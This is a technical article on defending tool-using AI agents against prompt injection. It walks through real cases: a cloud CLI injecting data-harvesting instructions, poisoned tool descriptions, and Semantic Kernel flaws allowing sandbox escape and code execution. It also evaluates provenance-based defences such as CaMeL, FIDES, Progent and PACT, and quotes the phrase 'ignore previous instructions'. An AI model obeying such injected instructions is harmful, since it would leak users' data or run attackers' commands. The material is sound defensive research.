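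The results of earlier calls can contain malicious instructions even when a reputable company runs the function. In December 2026, a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for managing its services was returning instructions to AI agents in place of normal answers. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to send back the computer's login name, its public IP address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and available tools. An agent that complied would have put those details into the arguments of its next call.

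Alibaba Cloud described the responses as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning them as prompts. There is no sign that any agent sent the data, and another user of the same forum couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The developer checked the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, but proof of who sent a response doesn't show that a model should follow the instructions in it.

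Function descriptions from another company's server reach the model before any function runs. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that changing a description, without changing the schema or code, can steer both the model's choice of function and the value of an argument. On one benchmark, models ran the function with the attacker's chosen value in 95.32% of cases on average, and the filters the researchers tested didn't lower this figure. In their illustration, a user asks for a summary of a project report, and a poisoned description leads the agent to open a file containing a private login key instead. Scanning the retrieved content for attacks would find nothing, because the report is harmless and the function does what its code specifies.

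A developer can store the reviewed description and have the orchestrator reject any later version until someone reviews it. This stops a server from changing a description unnoticed, but it doesn't catch one that was malicious from the start and looked natural to the reviewer. The function's own argument checks still apply in that case, because they don't depend on why the model chose a value.

Finally, hostile text can travel in the context that one function passes to another. Suppose a courier writes in a note that the shop has already agreed to a refund, and the main assistant repeats this in its brief for `assess_refund`. The inner model then receives the claim as a statement from the main assistant, with no sign that a courier wrote it. A full transcript would show where the note came from, unless the attacker disguised it with forged role markers. The inner model may then repeat the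 claim in its answer, which the main assistant receives as the output of the shop's own function. The orchestrator should therefore treat a prompt function's output as untrusted whenever any of its input was untrusted.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. For example, a document converter might have permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without access to that file could ask the program to convert a document and save the result there. The operating system would let the program overwrite the file because the program has permission, and nothing would check whether the user does.

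The shop's orchestrator is in the same position. It can send email from the shop's address and open a customer's record, which the courier can't do. Microsoft explained in July 2025 that a phishing email sent through a tricked assistant passes the standard checks for forged senders because it comes from the legitimate user's account. Likewise, a command that the assistant runs may have all of that user's permissions.

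An ordinary permission check doesn't catch this. The dispatcher's `check_allowed` step determines whether this customer may make this call, and customers may ask for emails about their own orders, so the call passes even if the courier's note supplied the recipient.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three things that together let an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending information out. The support assistant has all three, in its order records, courier notes and `send_email` function. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But no vendor can do this for someone who connects functions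 from several companies, because the combination may not exist in any one company's product.

Developers can use two kinds of defence, which Microsoft calls probabilistic and deterministic. A probabilistic defence, such as a system prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in documents, makes an attack less likely to succeed. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. Ordinary code can provide this guarantee for many arguments, and the right check depends on what the argument controls.

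### Recipients and web addresses

For a recipient, the safest rule is an allowlist, a list of permitted values that excludes everything else. The two-value `recipient` parameter suggested earlier is one, and the function's own code should enforce it:

```python
def send_email(customer, recipient, body):
    addresses = {"customer": customer.email,
                 "warehouse": WAREHOUSE_EMAIL}
    if recipient not in addresses:
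        raise CallError("Choose 'customer' or 'warehouse'.")
    deliver(addresses[recipient], remove_outside_links(body))
```

`customer` is ambient data from the login. The function also removes links to other websites from the email's body, because an attacker who can't redirect the email might still use it to send the customer a phishing link from the shop's address.

Web addresses need more care because they can carry data as well as name a destination. An attacker can get the model to add a customer's details to the end of an address on the attacker's server, and requesting that address sends the details to the attacker. The request can come from the user's browser rather than a function. Microsoft describes attacks in which the model's reply includes an image, and the browser sends the data when it tries to load the image.

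Suppose the shop adds a function that reads pages from its own site and the courier's:

```python
def fetch_page(url):
    parts = urlsplit(url)
    if parts.scheme != "https" or parts.hostname not in ALLOWED_HOSTS:
        raise CallError("This site is not on the permitted list.")
    return download(url, follow_redirects=False)
```

The code splits the address into its parts and compares the whole host name. A check of only the beginning of the address could accept `shop.example.attacker.example`, which starts with the shop's name but belongs to someone else. The function also does not follow redirects, because they could lead from a permitted site to a forbidden one.

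A general-purpose assistant can't list every site its users might want. For ChatGPT, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, designed to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

### File paths and CVE-2026-25592

One file can have many paths. In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so `exports/../customers.db` starts in the exports folder but leads to a file outside it. A function should therefore convert each path to its canonical form, the single full path that remains after the system has resolved the dots and any links, and only then check that it lies in a permitted folder:

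```python
EXPORTS = Path("/srv/exports").resolve()

def read_export(name):
    path = (EXPORTS / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(EXPORTS):
        raise CallError("Only files in the exports folder are available.")
    return path.read_text()
```

`is_relative_to` compares whole folder names. A plain text comparison would also accept a neighbouring folder called `/srv/exports-old`, because its path begins with `/srv/exports`.

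Microsoft's Semantic Kernel library lacked such a check in a function that its developers never meant the model to call. In May 2026, Microsoft published an analysis of this flaw (CVE-2026-25592) and a second one.

The flaw was in `SessionsPythonPlugin`, which lets an agent run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated computer in the cloud with its own files. Code in the sandbox can't touch the machine the agent runs on. The plugin moves files between the two using helper functions that run on the agent's machine. One of them, `DownloadFileAsync`, copies a file out of the sandbox and saves it at whatever path its `localFilePath` argument gives.

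In the .NET version, somebody had accidentally marked this helper with `[KernelFunction]`, a label that tells the library to offer a function to the model. The model could therefore call the helper and choose any path for the file. An attacker who could plant an instruction could escape the sandbox with two calls, even though each function worked as written. The first call would create a harmful program inside the sandbox, and the second would save it in a folder whose programs Windows starts the next time the user signs in.

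The flaw affects the library's .NET versions before 1.71.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity 9.9 out of 10 and classes it as path traversal, which means escaping a permitted folder. Microsoft's fix removed the label, so the model can no longer call the helper. For developers who call the helper from their own code, the fix added a check that converts the path to canonical form and compares it with a list of permitted folders.

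MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), also describes a workaround for anyone who can't upgrade immediately, using a filter that checks each call to the helper and allows only listed paths. The record showed no known exploitation as of 9 February 2026, three days after publication.

In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload function accepted any path on the agent's machine, so a planted instruction could make the agent copy private files, such as login keys, into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar protections, but developers have to switch them on.

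The path check would have limited the damage, but the accidental label was the deeper cause. The shop's dispatcher has one table listing every function the model may call, so a reviewer can read them all in one place. When a library builds this table from labels scattered through the code, one misplaced label adds a function that reviewers may not notice. Developers can guard against this with an automated test that fails if the model is offered a function that isn't on an approved list.

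### Database queries

A careless `get_order` might build its database query by joining pieces of text:

```python
# Unsafe
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'")
```

If `order_id` contains a quotation mark, the database treats the mark as the end of the value and reads whatever follows as part of the query. An attacker can use this to read or delete other records, an attack known as SQL injection after the language of the query. A parameterised query prevents it by sending the query and the values separately:

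```python
# Safe
db.execute("SELECT status, due, courier_note FROM orders "
           "WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
           (order_id, customer.id))
```

The database works out the structure of the query before it fills in the question marks, so a quotation mark in the order number is just another character. The second condition ensures that a customer can open only their own orders.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. A SQL query can use a question mark as a placeholder, which keeps untrusted values separate from the command. Language models have no equivalent, but developers can still use placeholders when they pass a model's output to a database, so that the output can't change the SQL command.

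Placeholders can't stand for the name of a table or column, so if the model chooses how to sort a list of orders, the code should translate a fixed set of options into column names. Placeholders also don't help if a function takes an entire query as its argument. A shop could replace such a function with several narrow ones. If analysts need to run arbitrary queries, the function should use a read-only database account limited to the tables they need.

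### Commands and CVE-2026-26030

Some functions turn an argument into program code or a system command. The second Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-26030, shows how this can happen in a function that appears to only search.

Microsoft demonstrated it with a hotel-finding assistant. The assistant kept its hotel data in the library's In-Memory Vector Store, which finds records by similarity of meaning, and the model could call `search_hotels` with a city. Before comparing meanings, the library narrowed the list to hotels in that city. It did this by inserting the city's name into the text of a short Python function and running that text with `eval`, which executes a string as code.

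With "Paris" as the city, this worked as intended. But a value containing a quotation mark could end the city's name early and add the attacker's own code, as in SQL injection. Strict mode wouldn't have prevented this, because the schema only required a string. In Microsoft's demonstration, one prompt started a program on the machine running the agent.

The library's developers had anticipated the risk and put three checks in front of `eval`:

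| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The text had to be a single short function of the kind Python calls a lambda | The attacker's code fitted inside a valid lambda |
| The code couldn't use names on a list of dangerous operations | Other names that led to the same operations weren't on the list |
| Python's built-in functions weren't available | The attacker's code reached what it needed through ordinary Python objects |

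The second check is a blocklist, which permits everything its developers didn't think to forbid. Microsoft considers blocklists inherently fragile in a language as flexible as Python, where code can perform the same operation in many ways.

The fix relies mainly on allowlists. The library now accepts only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons and simple arithmetic, and only calls to functions listed as safe. The only thing the code can refer to by name is the record it is processing. A blocklist remains as an extra layer to stop code from accessing Python's internal types.

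The flaw affects Python versions before 1.39.4 when the search function uses the In-Memory Vector Store as its data source with the default settings. Upgrading fixes it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) recommends not using this store in production without the upgrade. Someone may have exploited the flaw before the upgrade, so Microsoft advises affected companies to check that period for signs such as unexpected programs started by the agent.

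A developer writing a similar search can avoid the whole problem by comparing values directly:

```python
matches = [hotel for hotel in hotels if hotel.city == city]
```

Here `city` is never part of any code, so it doesn't matter what characters it contains. The general rule is not to give `eval`, or anything like it, a string that a model can influence.

The same applies to system commands. If a program builds a command as one string and gives it to a shell, the part of the operating system that interprets typed commands, certain characters in an argument can start a second command. The program should instead name a fixed program and pass each argument separately:

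```python
subprocess.run(["print-label", "--order", order_id], shell=False)
```

The function should still check that `order_id` has the right form, since the label program could have weaknesses of its own.

Some assistants, such as coding agents, exist to run code that a model has written, so this rule can't apply to them. They need a sandbox that contains no passwords and has little or no internet access. As CVE-2026-25592 shows, the developer also has to check every function that moves data into or out of the sandbox.

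### Least privilege

Any of these checks can contain mistakes, so each function should also have only the permissions its job requires, a principle called least privilege. For `get_order`, this means using a database account that can read orders but not change them. An attacker who found a flaw in the query still couldn't delete anything.

The principle also applies to amounts and frequency. The refund function can reject requests to refund more than the order's price or to refund the same order twice, and can refer requests above a fixed sum to a member of staff. OpenAI recommends setting such limits by asking what controls a human employee in the same job would have.

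If the orchestrator acts with one customer's permissions instead of the whole company's, a successful attack can reach only that customer's data. This is a large improvement for the shop, but it doesn't protect that customer, whose address and order history the courier's note was written to obtain. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't make the orchestrator harder to trick.

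### What it costs to distrust every argument

Microsoft concludes from its two flaws that developers must treat any parameter a model can influence as "attacker-controlled input". In both cases, the model had turned language into a function call, as it normally does, and the fault was in code that trusted the result.

This view has almost no downside for some checks. A parameterised query works equally well for a legitimate order number and a malicious one, and so do canonical paths and direct comparisons. The shop can also stop passing strings to `eval` without affecting customers. Developers should apply these rules to every argument, however trustworthy its source seems.

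Allowlists block more legitimate requests. Suppose a customer writes, "Send the delivery details to my sister", and gives her address. The two-value `recipient` parameter makes this impossible. If the shop accepts any address instead, the model's call will look the same whether the address came from the customer or from the courier's note, so a function that receives only the address can't accept one and refuse the other.

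The difficulty is greater when the user wants the assistant to act on outside content. A user who asks it to pay an attached invoice expects it to take the amount and account number from the invoice. Both are authority-bearing values that come from an outsider. Under the strictest reading of Microsoft's rule, the assistant could pay only companies already on a list, which would protect the user from fraud but also block the first payment to any new supplier.

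The user can confirm such calls. In Outlook, Microsoft's assistant can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that confirmation makes a product less convenient, though it can be very effective. It works best if the orchestrator shows the actual arguments, such as the recipient's full address, because a summary written by the model could repeat the attacker's account of what the call does. People are likely to approve without reading if they are asked often, so the shop should ask only when a wrong call would do real harm.

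A stricter policy would stop the assistant from taking any consequential action once it has read untrusted text. This would be nearly useless for the shop because every order record includes a courier's note, so the assistant couldn't email anybody or issue a refund after its first lookup.

A model that resists most attacks isn't enough to protect a function that can move money, because attackers can try repeatedly. OpenAI reports that most attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because training has taught the model to refuse. But if each attempt had a 3.77% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would have about a 54% chance (1 − 0.9623²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

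Microsoft's rule is therefore right about how code should handle an argument, but too broad to determine whether the argument is acceptable. The orchestrator can be less restrictive only if it also tracks where each value came from, so it can tell the sister's address from the courier's.

### How often attacks occur outside the laboratory

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) gives the most thorough count so far of prompt injections on the public web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about the subject. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections.

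Most of the injections weren't attempts to steal anything:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
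| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

A host is roughly one website. Some injections count towards more than one purpose. About 78% of the injections were in content from the site's own operator, and many seem to be protests against automated copying.

The rare injections aimed at theft matter more to the shop. Customer-support assistants were the main targets of the 13 attempts to steal data and of 157 attempts to make a system run a destructive command, such as deleting a database table. Khodayari and colleagues note that these assistants can often access customer data and internal systems, so even a rare attack could have serious consequences.

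They also tested whether models follow such text. They gave 13 models the task of summarising pages that contained 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats:

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
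| Complete response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between formats to hidden text. About 87% of the injections they found were invisible to human visitors. The page's structure can reveal this to a model, but conversion to plain text makes a hidden instruction look like an ordinary sentence. The low figures for the last two formats are partly misleading because many of those pages were too long for the model to process.

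A developer whose function reads web pages should therefore remove hidden text before converting a page to plain text, or pass the model a snapshot of the page. Asking the model to report suspicious text isn't enough, because in six cases a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

These percentages measure summaries, not function calls, and most of the injections were crude. The carefully written email in OpenAI's example succeeded far more often than anything in this experiment. The count is a minimum, since the search would have missed attacks in disguised wording, attacks in most other languages, and attacks that pages show only to AI visitors.

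Google searched the same public archive and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. Its researchers found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and attempts to keep AI agents away. They saw few attempts at theft and little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods in published research. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be small in absolute terms.

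More recent reports suggest that some attackers now want money. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In such an attack, the authority-bearing arguments would be the amount and the receiving account.

None of these surveys covers private emails, documents behind a login or fields such as the courier's note, which are the sources a support assistant reads most. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their archive underrepresents these sources. A shop can't estimate its risk from the figure of eight pages in a million, because an attacker who wants the shop's customer data has no reason to put the instruction on a public page.

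## Checking whether each argument was authorised

An office worker makes the request described earlier: summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient, so the orchestrator has to tell apart two calls to `send_email(recipient, body)` that look much the same:

| Case | Source of `recipient` | Source of `body` | Correct decision |
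|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | User | Web page | Allow |
| Attack | Web page | Web page | Block |

A rule that treats the call as a single unit gets one of these two cases wrong. Blocking the call whenever any argument depends on the web keeps the summary from reaching the boss, while allowing web content in any argument lets an attacker choose who receives the email. Fan and colleagues prove this for any monitor that gives each function a single security label. A rule that blocked only calls whose arguments all came from the web would handle both cases correctly, but it would miss an attack that changed the recipient of a message the user had dictated.

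The orchestrator needs to determine where each value came from, but the call doesn't include that information. Several designs recover it, and they differ mainly in how much they let the planning model read.

### CaMeL: planning without reading the page

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) welcomed Google DeepMind's CaMeL as a break from more than two years of little progress. According to TechSpot, CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work but never receives raw emails or documents. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools or memory, so an attacker who manipulates it can't make it take actions.

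The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the boss's email, the program might look like this:

```python
page = fetch_page("https://news.example/report")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
send_email(recipient="boss@company.example", body=summary)
```

The model writes the recipient into the program without having read the page, so an instruction in the page can't change it. A special interpreter runs the program and records the origin of each piece of data, including `summary`, which came from untrusted content. If a sensitive action depends on such a value, the interpreter can block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

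This protection has drawbacks. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and affects how many tasks the agent completes. Planning without reading a document is also awkward when the next step depends on its contents.

### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the ordinary call loop and attaches two kinds of label to the data. An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system combines values, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who could read every part may read it. For example, if one document is readable by the worker and the boss, and another by the worker and a lawyer, only the worker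 may read a summary of both. An orchestrator that enforced this rule would not email that summary to the boss, even if the worker had named the boss as the recipient.

Simple label tracking soon blocks too much. Once the model has read an untrusted page, anything it writes might reflect the page, so the system has to label every later call as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding the page from the planning model. It stores the text in memory and gives the model only a variable name:

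1. The model calls `fetch_page` and receives the name `#page_0` instead of the text.
2. It asks a quarantined model to summarise `#page_0` and receives the name `#summary_0`.
3. It calls `send_email` with the boss's address and `#summary_0`.
4. The orchestrator replaces the name with the summary, checks the labels and sends the email.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this separation in both CaMeL and FIDES to Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern.

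FIDES labels the call and each argument separately. In the example, the call and the recipient are trusted, but the body isn't. A policy can require a trusted call and recipient while accepting an untrusted body, which is what the worker's request needs.

FIDES can also handle some tasks in which the next step depends on hidden text. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any recent email requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers only true or false, and the planning model may then see the answer. Like the restricted outputs described earlier, this answer is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, so a policy can accept it. An attacker could still make the answer wrong.

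### Progent: rules about permitted values

Progent leaves the planning model free to read everything and checks the values in each proposed call against a list of rules. A rule for the boss's email could be written as:

```text
allow send_email when recipient == "boss@company.example"
```

The rule allows only the boss's address and sets no condition on the message body. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so it blocks a call with an attacker's address, wherever that address came from. It checks the rules with ordinary code, so the decision doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text was.

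Someone has to write these rules for every task. In Progent, a language model drafts them from the user's request before it has seen any outside content, then proposes changes as the work continues. Those changes could allow an attack that the old rules blocked, so a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the two sets. Progent adopts the new rules automatically if they allow no call that the old ones blocked. Otherwise, they need approval.

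In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the rules have to widen, and somebody has to approve the change. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the rules narrow to that recipient without approval. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction leads the model that drafts the rules to add `send_email`, the solver detects that the addition would widen them.

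The solver can't determine whether a wider rule is justified. Alice's list and the attacker's instruction both arrive by email and require new permissions, so the approver has to tell them apart.

### PACT: roles and provenance

Fan and colleagues' PACT combines a record of each value's origin with a description of what each argument does. The description, which they call a contract, assigns every argument one of six roles:

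| Role | What it covers | Usual minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipients, web addresses, file paths, accounts | `USER` |
| Command | Shell commands and queries that change data | `TRUSTED` or `USER`, depending on the function |
| Credential | Passwords and access keys | `TRUSTED` |
| Content | Message bodies, summaries, reports | `EXTERNAL` |
| Selector | Identifiers and filters that pick out an object | Set for each function |
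| Control | Settings such as "overwrite" | Set for each function |

The trust levels form an order:

`TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL`

Constants from the program are `TRUSTED`, and values from the user's instructions are `USER`. Structured results from internal functions are `TOOL_OUTPUT`. Web pages, emails, retrieved files and responses from outside services are `EXTERNAL`.

Each value carries a tag with its set of origins *O*, its trust level *t* and any outstanding obligations *B*, which are conditions that something still has to satisfy before the value can be used. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

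merge(⟨O₁, t₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, t₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(t₁, t₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The combined result keeps every origin and obligation and takes the lower of the two trust levels, so combining text from a web page with more trusted text can't raise the web text's trust level.

Before a call runs, PACT checks each argument. Its trust must reach the minimum for that argument, none of its origins may be on the argument's forbidden list, and every obligation must have been met. In the worker's request, the recipient has the origin set {user} and the trust level `USER`. The summary combines the user's instruction with the page, so its origins are {user, web page} and its trust is min(`USER`, `EXTERNAL`) = `EXTERNAL`. The checks give these results:

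| Value | Role | Minimum trust | Actual trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss's address | Target | `USER` | `USER` | Pass |
| Summary | Content | `EXTERNAL` | `EXTERNAL` | Pass |
| Address planted in the page | Target | `USER` | `EXTERNAL` | Block |

The list of forbidden origins catches attacks that a check of the trust level could miss. Suppose text from a web page passes through an internal formatting function, whose output PACT labels `TOOL_OUTPUT`. If PACT checked only the trust level, an argument that accepts tool output would accept this text. But the text's origin set still includes the web page, so a contract that forbids web content in that argument will block it. When Fan and colleagues stopped tracking origins across steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%. When they removed the roles instead, PACT still blocked every attack but allowed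 only 40% of ordinary calls.

With these rules, the shop can now send delivery details to a customer's sister. An address that the customer types has `USER` trust and passes, but one from the courier's note has `EXTERNAL` trust and fails. The rules don't protect `order_id` in the same way, because somebody else's order number also has `USER` trust if the customer types it, so the shop still needs the ownership check in its database query.

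### Are CaMeL and FIDES whole-call defences?

Fan and colleagues present PACT as an advance on CaMeL and FIDES, which they describe as making one decision about the whole call. They support this with a test of 17 scenarios, nine ordinary and eight hostile, in which the origin of every value was known:

| Defence | Ordinary calls allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES (reimplemented) | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
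| CaMeL (reimplemented) | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| PACT | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

The description doesn't fit CaMeL well, because CaMeL's interpreter traces individual pieces of data, so a policy could treat the recipient and the body differently. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) lists CaMeL as working at the level of values in its comparison of defences. Fan and colleagues also built their own simplified versions of both rivals instead of reproducing the full systems, so their result is weak evidence against CaMeL, though it is good evidence against whole-call policies.

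The criticism is partly right about FIDES. Costa and colleagues explain how a policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message, so the design supports argument-level checks. In their experiments, however, the integrity policy checked only the call's label, not the labels of its arguments. In one task, the user asked the agent to add Alice to whichever Slack channel had the fewest messages. The channel's name came from untrusted data, and the policy allowed the call, as the user wanted. But it would also have allowed the call if an attacker had chosen the channel name.

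PACT doesn't cover attacks that make the model call a dangerous function with harmless-looking values. The shop's `submit_refund()` has no arguments, so PACT would have nothing to check if a courier's note led the model to propose calling it. In CaMeL and FIDES, the note wouldn't have reached the planning model. A shop therefore needs some control over which text can trigger a call, as well as a check on each argument.

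### How AgentDojo tests a defence

Most of these designs have results on AgentDojo, the test environment introduced earlier. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces, each with its own functions and stored data:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
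| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A user task might be to pay the bill in a particular file, and an attacker's goal might be to send as much money as possible to their own account. Some of the stored data contains placeholders where a researcher can insert the attack text. The agent then works on the task by calling functions that read and change the data.

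Ordinary code judges the outcome by inspecting the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code rather than a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

The scoring code also has faults. Costa and colleagues found that one Slack test counted an attack as successful when the agent proposed the forbidden call, even if the policy blocked it. Anyone testing a defence that blocks calls after the agent proposes them should inspect by hand the attacks scored as successful.

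### What the defences achieved

Costa and colleagues manually reviewed the successful attacks and found 152 against an unprotected agent using GPT-4o. With label checks switched on, they found none. They tried only one style of attack, but the policy doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack text is. The loss of ordinary function was considerable, as their results with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, show:

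| Environment | Tasks completed without label checks | With label checks | With label checks and FIDES's hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Hidden variables recovered much of the loss in every area except travel, where the policy already allowed most of the necessary calls. Many of the remaining banking failures were by design, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy forbids a payment once the planning model has read untrusted text.

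Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o and reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the number of tasks completed. In this test they automatically approved every wider set of rules, which they regard as the worst case. Without updates, the initial rules reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules drafted before the agent had read anything hostile.

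Fan and colleagues ran PACT on five models. On the three they call the strongest, it blocked every attack:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL | PACT | Attacks blocked, no defence | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

CaMeL also blocked every attack, but PACT's task completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher. PACT's rate was 4 to 13 points lower than the rate with no defence.

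The percentages correspond to counts out of AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals. The undefended Qwen models had already blocked 26 of them, so PACT's perfect security score means it stopped only one more. That score is also statistically compatible with a true rate of about 88%. For the other two models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper reports PACT's security as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another. All five models are now old, and a current model would probably complete more of the tasks.

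The main practical difficulty with PACT is assigning roles and origins correctly. Fan and colleagues' automatic method assigns roles from the names and descriptions in a function's schema. To find a value's origin, it searches for an exact match in the user's messages and earlier results, then applies rules for common transformations, and uses a language model for the rest. On 20 real functions offered through the Model Context Protocol, it assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins correctly. If the two kinds of error were independent, the method would get both right for about two-thirds of arguments.

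Mistaking a target for content is much worse than the reverse, because it lets an attacker choose the recipient instead of blocking a legitimate call. When Fan and colleagues changed 20% of roles at random in a simulation, PACT still blocked 90.5% of attacks. When they relabelled every target as content, it blocked only 40%. In practice, the most serious remaining error was trusting a function's output too much.

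A small shop can avoid role errors by writing the roles itself. In a week-long trial with 15 functions, Fan and colleagues spent 75 minutes preparing the contracts. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks it encountered and none of the 267 ordinary calls. The shop can also accept a recipient only if it exactly matches something the customer typed, so that no language model has to judge the recipient, which is the most dangerous argument.

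### IntentFlow: trusted values that nobody requested

A value can come from a reliable source and still be wrong. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to send a quarterly summary to their manager, and the model picks `legal-team@company.com` from the company directory. Nobody planted the address, and the directory is trusted, so a check of provenance alone will let the email go to the wrong department. Ameur and colleagues call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". Such values might come from an outdated directory, an old email thread or a document that an insider has altered.

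IntentFlow checks the source of each authority-bearing argument and also compares the argument with the user's request. A language model first turns the request into an intent contract, which lists the action and the permitted recipients, file paths and other targets. A manually maintained directory translates aliases such as "my manager" into addresses such as `manager@company.com`. When the planning model proposes a call, IntentFlow allows it, blocks it, asks the user, or rewrites some of the call's content before running it.

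Ameur and colleagues tested IntentFlow on 200 artificial attacks. It let 24 through (12.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.2% to 17.2%), while a provenance check alone let 101 through (50.5%). IntentFlow also allowed all 200 matching ordinary tasks and 46 of 50 harder ones.

The attacks that remained were all of one kind:

| What the attack changed | Attacks | Succeeded against IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
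| Authority-bearing arguments | 134 | 0 |
| Database queries | 34 | 0 |
| Content and other data fields | 32 | 24 |

The 24 successful attacks altered email subjects, event descriptions and file contents. An attacker could use these fields to send a phishing message to the recipient the user intended. IntentFlow accepts text from documents in these fields because ordinary tasks require it, so the 12.0% success rate mostly reflects how many attacks of this kind the researchers included.

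A separate set of 50 attacks used only values from trusted sources. The provenance check let all 50 through, while IntentFlow blocked them all. A simplified version of CaMeL that accepted only values written word for word in the request also blocked all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 ordinary tasks in which the user had referred to a person or service by another name. IntentFlow allowed all of these because of its directory.

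In the main test of 200 attacks, checking intent without provenance let through 74, while IntentFlow let through 24. Separate checks on database queries accounted for most of the difference, and provenance accounted for at most 16 attacks. However, the researchers had supplied a correct intent contract for every task, and provenance could matter much more when the contract is unreliable.

The test also supplied the correct role for every argument and marked which documents contained injections, both of which a real system has to work out itself. When Ameur and colleagues inferred roles automatically for 150 arguments from six outside services, they missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing arguments, which would then skip the strict check. They also replaced the supplied contracts with ones that a language model wrote, and none of 400 decisions changed. They conclude that the benchmark was too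 easy to show whether the model writes contracts accurately.

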